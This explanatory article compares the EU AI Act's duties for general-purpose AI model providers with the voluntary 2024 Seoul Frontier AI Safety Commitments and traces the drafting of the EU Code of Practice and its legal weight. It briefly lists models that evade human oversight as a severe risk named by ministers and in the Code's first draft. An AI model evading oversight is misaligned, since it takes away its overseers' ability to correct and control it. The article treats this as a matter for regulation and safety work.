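# The EU AI Act and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments: how voluntary pledges and binding rules for general-purpose models interact

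## What companies promised in Seoul and what the AI Act requires

On 21 May 2024, ministers of the member states, meeting as the Council of the European Union, gave final approval to the AI Act, a law on artificial intelligence for the whole EU market. The same day, as the AI Seoul Summit opened, sixteen technology companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises about the most capable AI models.

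The Seoul commitments and the AI Act both cover the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Under both, developers are expected to look for serious dangers in those models, reduce them and protect the models from attack. The commitments are a public pledge that the companies made with two governments as hosts, while the Act is a law backed by a regulator and fines. The two texts share a good deal of vocabulary, so it is easy to overestimate how similar they are.

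### The Seoul commitments

The United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the summit and announced the pledges. Nine of the sixteen companies were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government, in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), stressed that the group included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. It added more organisations to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, and Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, counts twenty in all, including Nvidia. Ten countries and the EU signed a different text at the summit,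 the Seoul Declaration, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, the companies define frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities" of the most advanced models, so the pledge does not cover older and weaker models.

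Eight undertakings, numbered I to VIII, stand under three outcomes. Undertakings I to V belong to the outcome that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively. Undertaking VI belongs to accountability, and VII and VIII to transparency towards outsiders, governments included. In plain words:

- I: Companies assess the risks of a frontier model or system across its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. Where appropriate they also take account of tests by independent evaluators or governments.
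- II: They set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and they monitor how close a model comes to them. They explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risk. Trusted outsiders should have a say in the definition, home governments among them as appropriate.
- III: They describe how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by protecting unreleased model weights (the numerical values a model has learned in training, with which a thief could run it).
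- IV: They set out in advance what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. They develop or deploy it further only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they do not develop or deploy the model at all.
- V: They keep investing in their ability to do all this, check that their safeguards still suffice, and both contribute to and take into account emerging best practice, international standards and science.
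- VI: They adhere to undertakings I to V, with internal governance that they keep under review and with roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources assigned to the work.
- VII: They tell the public how they carry out undertakings I to VI, except where publication would add to the danger or expose commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They still share the withheld detail with trusted actors, such as their home governments, as appropriate.
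- VIII: They explain "how, if at all" governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the company's framework and the company's adherence to it.

Undertaking IV is the boldest of the eight because a company promises to give up a product. How much that promise restricts a company depends on undertaking II, under which each company sets its own risk thresholds. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds. The commitments allow a company to define them by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which a model is deployed. The only general condition is that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

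The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight undertakings, twice in the first. It qualifies testing before and during training, the use of outside evaluations, the role of home governments in setting thresholds, and the sharing of confidential information. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Of the original sixteen companies, only Mistral AI, which is French, is based in the EU, so the pledge gives EU authorities no regular claim to confidential information from the other fifteen.

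Separately from the numbered undertakings, the companies affirmed a list of "current best practices". They said they would:

- have internal and external testers attack their models in search of severe and novel threats (red-teaming);
- work toward sharing information;
- invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders who might leak weights;
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
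- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly what their models can do, where they fail and which uses are inappropriate;
- give priority to research on societal risks;
- build AI that helps with "the world's greatest challenges".

Some of the promises are much easier to check than others. An outsider can see whether a company rewards people for reporting flaws, but it is hard to imagine what would count as breaking the last promise on the list.

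The only commitment with a deadline was for each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, a company sets out its thresholds, its safeguards and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. The company also uses the framework to show that it has kept its other commitments. Anyone can independently check whether a company published its framework on time.

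The commitments also say that, because the science is still developing, the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve in the future". A company that changes its approach must tell the public and give its reasons. Read narrowly, this clause lets companies improve their testing methods or redraw a threshold as evidence comes in. It can also be read more widely, because the words in brackets cover all eight undertakings, including the promise to stop in undertaking IV. On that reading, a company could drop the promise, publish an explanation and still comply with the commitments. The wording seems to favour the wider reading slightly, but the commitments don't name anyone who could decide which reading is correct.

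The largest difference from a law is that the Seoul text has no supervisor to check the frameworks, no penalty for a company that publishes none, and no way for an employee, a customer or a rival to bring a complaint. Under Undertaking VI, companies set up the governance that holds them accountable. The remaining check is publicity. The UK government published a comment from Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, who expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them on the same page and added that the voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

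### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a regulation in the EU's legal sense. Its closing clause, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, makes it "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". Companies must obey the text as it stands, and national parliaments don't have to pass their own versions first, unlike with a directive, the EU's other main form of legislation.

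Most of the Act deals with AI systems, the finished products that people use. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* sorts them into four levels of risk, from banned practices to uses with minimal or no risk. A model is a component of such systems, and the same model may be used in both a homework helper and software that ranks job applicants. General-purpose models therefore have their own chapter, Chapter V, with duties that do not depend on any single use.

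The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into a variety of other systems or applications. A provider is the person or body that builds such a model, or commissions someone else to build it, and then places it on the market under its own name or brand. Free models count as well as paid ones. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association for privacy lawyers and officers, stresses that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. A provider can be of any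 nationality, so a Californian company that offers its model in the EU counts as one. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists one extra duty for providers established outside the EU, who must appoint a representative in the EU.

The stricter duties depend on the term "systemic risk", which Article 3 defines as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".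 The Seoul definition of frontier AI uses almost the same words, but the EU added a presumption based on the computation used in training and gave the Commission power to designate further models, according to the text of the Commission's guidelines at PPC Land (2025). The Seoul commitments let companies judge which of their own models were at the frontier. They also left "severe risks" undefined, while the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers fundamental rights.

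Two layers of duties follow. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, which incorporates the amendments of July 2026, a provider must do four things:

- draw up technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, keep it up to date, and hand it on request to the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for such models) or to national authorities;
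- give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have reserved their works against automated copying;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

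Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information are exempt from the first two duties. They must still meet the other two, and the exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk. Article 53 also requires all providers to cooperate with the authorities.

These duties mostly concern documentation, and they overlap only partly with the Seoul commitments. The Seoul text does not mention copyright, and the companies do not promise in it to describe their training data. Undertaking VII is addressed to the public, but only one of the four documents under Article 53, the training summary, must be public. Providers may restrict the other three to the authorities and business customers.

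The closer relative of the Seoul commitments is Article 55, which adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. As activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the text, a provider must:

- under point (a), evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and a record of that testing;
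- under point (b), assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, together with their sources, whether they come from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
- under point (c), keep track of serious incidents and possible corrective measures, document them and report the relevant information "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities;
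- under point (d), ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model.

Undertakings I to VIII of the Seoul commitments include no equivalent of the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition refers to the malfunctioning of an AI system, so it applies once harm has occurred in use.

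Points (a) to (d) of Article 55 do not require providers to set thresholds, publish a safety framework or abandon a model. They require providers to mitigate systemic risk but do not specify how much mitigation is enough. Someone who read only Article 55 could fairly conclude that the Seoul companies had promised more than the Act requires. But the duty to "assess and mitigate" is binding and is not qualified by "as appropriate", and a regulator may find a provider's mitigation inadequate even if the provider stayed within its own limits.

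The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to 10 July 2025, turns the brief requirements of Articles 53 and 55 into concrete measures. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Article 53 lets a provider rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a technical standard made at the Commission's request) is available. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Eight days after the Code, the Commission adopted guidelines on who and what the duties cover, as DLA Piper reported in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

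Providers send their documents and incident reports to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, dates the Office's establishment to February 2024 and contrasts its central role with the rules for AI systems, which national authorities mainly enforce. Article 3 of the Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every mention of the Office in the Act as a mention of the Commission. In law, the institution that helped negotiate the Act and promotes European AI therefore also supervises the model providers. Recital 31 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, the amending law of July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms the Commission's "exclusive competence" over general-purpose models.

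### When the duties began

The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online, and entered into force on 1 August. Its entry into force did not by itself require model providers to do anything, because Article 113 phases in the rules over several years.

Since 2 August 2025, Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act have imposed duties on any provider that places a new general-purpose model on the EU market. The safety frameworks promised in Seoul were due six months earlier, so in the interim only the voluntary pledge applied to developers' models.

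The Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets August 2025 as the start date for the model chapter "with the exception of Article 101", the article on those fines, which applies from the Act's general starting date. The Commission's powers to supervise and investigate model providers began on the same general date, because they are in Chapter IX, which was not brought forward to 2025. Between August 2025 and August 2026, a provider could breach the law and face no fine for it. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change either of the dates for model providers or amend Article 53 or Article 55.

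General-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) refers to this special rule in Article 111(3), and Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* (2025) reported that the extension was meant to give suppliers time to adapt their models. The extension covers every model that was already on the EU market when the companies met in Paris in February 2025.

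## How the pledges and the law were made side by side, 2023 to 2025

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. A company that trained a large language model and left others to build products on it would have had very few obligations under the proposal.

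The member states made the first change in December 2022, when they adopted a position in the Council that applied some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI and left the Commission to settle the details later. Parliament went further in June 2023 and added duties for the developers of "foundation models", its name for models that are trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. By the autumn, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), the rise of ChatGPT had disrupted the negotiations on the law.

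Fifteen industry associations, led by the trade body CCIA Europe, complained that Parliament and the member states had both abandoned the Act's original technology-neutral approach. They wanted any rules on foundation models to apply only to high-risk uses.

By then, negotiators from the Commission, Parliament and the Council were meeting in closed talks known as trilogues. Parliament and Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed a stricter tier of rules for "high-impact" foundation models. According to *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023), the plan included simulated attacks on a model before release and outside audits afterwards. The talks deadlocked on 10 November 2023 because France, Germany and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for these models.

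### The paper by France, Germany and Italy

Eight days later, the three governments circulated a joint paper with their alternative. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called it a U-turn.

In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), Italy, France and Germany said they had welcomed the Commission's proposal from the beginning. They wrote that the Act regulates the application of AI and "not the technology as such", because the risks lie in how people apply AI systems. They therefore proposed to distinguish models from general-purpose AI systems, the products available for specific applications, and to apply the legal rules to the systems. They described binding rules for the models themselves as "un-tested norms". Their stated motives were also economic, as they wanted European companies to emerge in the global race.

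For foundation models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could follow the principles that the G7 countries had just agreed in the Hiroshima process, which were voluntary guidelines for developers of advanced AI. The mandatory part was a model card, a document that developers would publish for each model. It would list the model's number of parameters, intended use, known limitations, and results from bias studies and security tests, all based on what developers already did. A governance body could write guidelines and check that companies used the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would make suspected violations public.

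There would be no sanctions at first. After an observation period, the EU could set up a system of sanctions if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency rules and failed to correct the breaches, but it would first have to analyse the failures and assess the impact.

The three governments also rejected any "two-tier approach". According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, an earlier plan would have bound only the major providers, most of them American, to the code, and the governments feared that customers would then trust smaller European providers less. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, defended the paper by arguing that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted "to play in the top AI league".

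Parliament's side reacted angrily, and one of its officials told Euractiv anonymously that the paper was "a declaration of war". According to Agence Europe, Brando Benifei, one of the two members of Parliament in charge of the Act, had said on 15 November that taking the model rules out of the text and leaving them to a later body might unblock the talks, but that he did not want to do so.

Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, made the fullest case against the paper. He wrote that the governments had acted under pressure from two European developers, Aleph Alpha and Mistral, and that their plan amounted to "lofty ethical principles" without outside checks or penalties. He asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it. He also expected the plan to shift the costs of compliance and liability from a few large developers to the thousands of small firms and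 public agencies that adapt their models, even though a flaw in a model spreads to every product built on it. On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter that an AI Act that left out foundation models would be "a historic failure".

Bareis was right about penalties but somewhat unfair about outside checks, since the paper did provide for a governance body and for publicly naming suspected offenders. Developers' own practice would also have determined what went into the cards, so a regulator could have checked whether a card existed but not demanded a safer model.

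Industry had a different, more practical objection to the tiers. In a joint letter of 23 November, companies and associations told the negotiators through DIGITALEUROPE (2023), another trade association, that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". The negotiators had to find some answer to this objection.

### The December 2023 compromise

The negotiators met again on 6 December and reached a deal late on 8 December. They put the duties for model providers into the law itself and kept two tiers, which became the general duties of Article 53 and the stricter ones of Article 55. They also agreed that the Act would presume a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations).

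The three governments lost on the tiers and on the binding duties, but parts of the final Act resemble their plan. The Act provides for codes of practice, its technical documentation covers much of what the model cards would have covered, and the AI Office took the place of the proposed governance body. The year between the start of the duties and the start of the fines resembles the observation period, except that the power to fine began on a fixed date and did not depend on repeated breaches. These similarities alone do not show that the plan influenced the Act. The codes are the part that most plausibly came from the November paper, because the three governments had asked for codes, while Parliament had wanted the rules in the law itself.

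The remaining steps were formal. According to SiliconANGLE's *EU greenlights AI Act as tech giants commit to responsible model development* (2024), the member states agreed on the text in February 2024 and Parliament approved it a few weeks later. Only the Council's final vote was left for May.

### Company policies, from Bletchley to Seoul

The voluntary pledges came out of British policy. The British government had long held that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", as it wrote in a July 2022 paper. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of AI regulation in the UK, quotes that paper. France, Germany and Italy took up the same view in 2023. After ChatGPT came out, the British government began to doubt that this approach was enough, but it still passed no law on the development of frontier models. Instead it set up an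 institute to study them and invited other governments and the companies to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

In September the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading developers for their safety policies. Six of them, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, published theirs on 27 October. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* records that the government issued a paper on good practice the same day. The paper included an idea called "responsible capability scaling", under which a developer would decide in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify if it found them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause until it had better safeguards. The government stressed that the paper was a point of reference that nobody had to follow.

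Some companies already worked this way. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. Ritchie and colleagues trace the Seoul commitments to these three frameworks. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to do what three of them had already committed to in writing. The "responsible capability scaling" of October 2023 had also outlined the thresholds in undertaking II and the promise to stop in undertaking IV.

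The Seoul text can be traced fairly clearly to company frameworks and a British request. The EU negotiations ran through the same weeks. They deadlocked eight days after the Bletchley summit ended, and the three-country paper came eight days after that. The paper refers to the G7's principles but not to Bletchley or the companies' new policies.

The Act and the Seoul commitments share one phrase in their descriptions of the most advanced models, and it probably comes from the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023. There, governments including the EU described frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The EU endorsed that wording only five weeks before the December deal on the Act, though the Act's drafters may have arrived at it independently.

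### 21 and 22 May 2024

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the sixteen companies' commitments as the Seoul summit opened, and ministers in the Council of the EU approved the AI Act in Brussels. Heads of state and government also met by video link that day and adopted the Seoul Declaration. The official texts give dates but no times, so they don't establish the order of these events. Ministers met in Seoul the next day and issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

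The EU signed both government texts in its own name. France, Germany and Italy also signed both, while Spain and the Netherlands signed only the second. China signed neither, according to the lists of signatories that the Australian Government reproduces, although the Chinese company Zhipu.ai had signed the company pledge.

In the Declaration, the leaders "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a weaker verb than the "welcome" they give a plan for joint work on safety science. They also say they are supporting the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. By signing, the EU acknowledged the company pledges but took on no duty to check them. The ministers went further on 22 May, recognising their role in setting up frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models "in our respective jurisdictions", which the EU had done the day before. They also announced work on shared risk thresholds, the point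 Stieffatre reported to readers in Brussels in *At AI Seoul Summit, Member States and Internet multinationals make safety commitments*.

In The Next Web's *New global AI safety commitments echo EU's risk-based approach* (2024), Maria Koskinen, a policy manager at the Finnish company Saidot, said that governments and companies seemed to be learning from the AI Act's risk-based approach. She said the main difference was that the Seoul pledges let companies set their own thresholds. The resemblance is weaker than the headline suggests. Both texts scale precautions to risk, but the Act's four risk levels classify uses, whereas the Seoul thresholds measure how dangerous a model has become, an idea that came from the companies and the British government.

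The Seoul commitments could not have influenced the text of the Act, because the member states and Parliament had settled it before the companies met in Seoul. The Council voted on the finished text the same day as that meeting, which seems to be a coincidence.

Yoshua Bengio treated the pledge and the law as parts of one system. In the version of his remark that Tech Monitor printed, he said that regulation would have to accompany the voluntary commitment and called the pledge "an important step forward" towards an international system of AI governance. Five months later he was helping to draft the EU's Code.

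On 29 May the Commission presented the AI Office, which it had formally created earlier in the year. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* (2024) reproduces the announcement. Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, spoke of 140 staff and of Europe as "a global standard-setter in AI". Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the Commission, said the Office would evaluate and test general-purpose AI. Within nine days the EU had passed the law, signed the two Seoul texts and presented a supervisor, but it still had no detailed account of what the supervisor should expect from a company.

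### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Code had to supply that account, and the Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means and how companies should organise themselves to manage it. Work began on 30 September 2024. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in the wider meetings, along with representatives of the member states and observers from inside and outside Europe.

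The drafters worked quickly. The European Commission announced the first draft on 14 November in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Participants had two weeks to comment and sent 354 submissions. The second draft came out on 19 December, and its comment period ran over Christmas to 15 January. The third followed in March 2025. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs in addition to the general meetings.

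The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists nineteen commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. The third draft had sixteen, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), and the final Safety and Security chapter has ten. Part of the reduction came from merging commitments. But the first two drafts also envisaged "key performance indicators" that the AI Office could use to check whether a company had done what it promised, and the final chapter has only commitments and measures.

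The Act required the drafters to take "international approaches" into account, and they said that they did. Their examples in the first two drafts were standards or metrics from AI safety institutes and standard-setting organisations. They also mentioned research on AI governance, EU codes such as the one on disinformation and, from the second draft on, best practice in industry. Neither the opening statements of those drafts nor the recitals of the final chapter name the Seoul commitments. The drafters' statements therefore show only that they drew on international and industry practice, of which the Seoul commitments were by then a prominent part.

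The Code's provisions suggest a closer relation to the Seoul commitments. The central document that the Code requires is a safety framework, which the Seoul companies had also promised to publish by February 2025. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required companies to define a tier of severity at which a risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". Undertaking II of the Seoul commitments similarly refers to severe risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the final chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) requires a company to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" governments and other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead with a model. Undertaking VIII commits companies to explaining "how, if at all" such outsiders take part.

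Both early drafts also use the conditional logic of the company frameworks. If a model has a given capability, the company puts specified mitigations in place, and indicators show whether it has done so. Drafters who knew the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have taken this logic from them rather than from the Seoul pledge. The essay *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) treats the Code's second draft, the Seoul pledge and a set of voluntary commitments by seventeen Chinese developers in 2024 as signs of one trend towards such frameworks.

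Several of the drafters had first-hand experience of the voluntary track. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, introduces the nine people who wrote the safety chapter. Nitarshan Rajkumar had co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Alexander Zacherl had worked there in its early days. Markus Anderljung came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose director had commented on the Seoul pledges for the British government. Bengio had led the scientific report that ministers discussed in Seoul. This overlap in people could explain the similar wording, but it does not show which text a given phrase came from.

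One explicit link between the Code and the Seoul summit comes from the governments' texts. In Seoul, leaders stated their ambition to build an international network for AI safety science. The final Code has companies take account of information from initiatives "such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes", if the AI Office has endorsed them for the purpose. The risks also overlap. On 22 May 2024, the ministers named help with chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight as examples of severe risk. Six months later, the first draft of the Code listed both, together with cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination.

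*The GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper by the think tank interface, argues that the Code matters because it is tied to enforceable law, unlike the Seoul commitments and the G7 process. That tie also made the Code harder to draft. A regulator could later judge a company by any sentence in it, so companies had good reason to dispute each one.

### The letter asking for a delay

The drafters missed the 2 May 2025 deadline for the Code. Two months later, companies still had no final version, and the duties for new models were to begin on 2 August.

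In an open letter on 3 July, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas and Mistral AI, asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to "stop the clock" for two years on both the duties for general-purpose models and the rules for high-risk systems. They argued that unclear and overlapping EU rules were holding back European companies, and that a delay would give the EU time to simplify the rules.

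The strongest argument for the request was about timing, because a company could hardly prepare to follow a code it had not seen. But two years was a long delay to request over a code that was two months late, and the model duties themselves had been public since July 2024. Mistral's signature is the most revealing. Bareis had named the company in 2023 among those that pressed for self-regulation, and it had joined the Seoul pledge in 2024. Now it asked for more time before similar but binding duties took effect.

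The Commission refused the next day and published the Code on 10 July. The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the safety chapter called it "the best framework of its kind in the world" in a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also admitted to "difficult trade-offs" and asked the Commission to review the text regularly, for example every two years. Providers about to release a new model had 23 days to read the Code before the duties began.

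## How the EU's voluntary code gains legal effect, and who signed it

The Code was not legally binding when the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Thirteen outside experts had written it, and neither Parliament nor the Council had voted on it. It has legal weight only because the AI Act attaches consequences to codes of practice. Article 56 sets out how a code is drawn up and who assesses it. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers rely on one to demonstrate compliance, and Article 101 makes it a factor in calculating fines.

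### From draft to accepted code

Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates drawing up codes at EU level. It may invite all providers of general-purpose models to take part, and civil society groups, academics and other experts may support the work. A code should at least cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including the types and sources of systemic risk and ways to assess and manage them. The AI Office itself arranged for independent chairs to write the text, which the article does not provide for.

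Under the original version of Article 56(6), the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, then had to judge jointly whether the finished text covered the duties. Both published positive assessments on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* therefore describes the Code as "an adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance.

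In an optional second stage, the original paragraph let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of member states votes, and so give the code "general validity" within the EU. It was never clear what general validity would have added. The Commission once said it would turn adherence into a means of demonstrating compliance, which would have left the Code with little legal effect until then. On a more drastic reading, an approved code would have become the only accepted means of demonstrating compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it.

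The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed the second stage, approval by implementing act. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations, takes "utmost account" of the Board's opinion and publishes the result. The reason given in Recital 41 of the Omnibus is that codes have only "limited legal effect", so an implementing act is not strictly necessary. Older guides to the Act still describe that approval as the last step.

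After the amendment, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still mention an "approved code of practice", although the Act no longer contains a procedure for approving one. Recital 41 addresses this by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". Recitals explain a law and are not rules themselves, but courts use them to interpret the rules. Recital 41 also cites Article 54(2), but the correct reference must be Article 55(2), since Article 54 covers the representatives of providers from outside the EU. This looks like a drafting error and seems unlikely to decide a case.

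Under Article 56, the Commission could also have laid down common rules by implementing act if no code had been ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office had found the text inadequate. Providers would have had less influence over those rules, so even those that disliked the idea of a code had a good reason to help draft it.

### Why the Code gives no presumption of conformity

Many descriptions of the Code wrongly say that its signatories are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The law firm UGGC Avocats, for example, wrote in *A Look Back At The Controversial Publication Of The First General-purpose AI Code Of Practice* that signatories should benefit from "a presumption of compliance". The mistake is understandable because EU product law often works this way. When a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements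 until someone shows otherwise.

The AI Act grants a presumption of conformity to providers that comply with harmonised standards, but not to those that rely on codes of practice. Under Article 53(4), in the European Commission's current text, providers may use codes "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. Complying with a harmonised standard gives them "the presumption of conformity", but only as far as the standard covers the duties in question. Article 55(2), as activeMind.legal reproduces it, uses the same wording about standards for models with systemic risk. The European Parliament and Council confirmed the distinction in July 2026, writing in recital 41 of the Omnibus that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

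The distinction would matter most in a dispute, for example if a provider tested a model as the Code recommends and the tests missed a serious danger. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to presume that it had complied. A provider that followed the Code offers its adherence as evidence, and the Commission decides how much weight to give it. The Code's statement of objectives says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

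Signatories probably have more protection in practice than the statute guarantees. The Commission has publicly declared the Code adequate, so it would have to explain why it was fining a company that had faithfully carried out every measure. But that protection depends on the Commission's wish to be consistent and on how a court would view a change in its position.

The Code is also legally a stopgap, since providers may rely on it only until a harmonised standard is published. The Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models when the Code took effect.

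### What a signatory gets

To sign, a provider sends the AI Office a form signed by someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, there is no deadline, and a signatory may withdraw at any time.

The main benefit of signing is a change in how the European Commission supervises the company. The Commission says it will focus on monitoring whether signatories adhere to the Code, and will place more trust in them because they are open about how they comply. When it invited providers to sign in July 2025, it advertised "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". A signatory can organise its compliance work around a known list of measures instead of the short wording of Article 55.

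The European Commission also gave signatories some leniency at the start, because the Code was only weeks old when the duties began and measures such as stronger cybersecurity take time. It said it would not necessarily treat incomplete implementation directly after signing as a broken commitment, and would assume good faith and work with the company. This leniency applied to the Code and did not change when Articles 53 and 55 began to apply.

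Signing the code may also help a provider that faces a fine. Under the rule reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must take account of commitments made in codes of practice when it sets the amount of a model provider's fine. The article does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine, but it is usually read to mean that a company that kept its commitments can expect a lower one. By the same logic, the Commission could impose a higher fine on a company that signed a commitment and then disregarded it.

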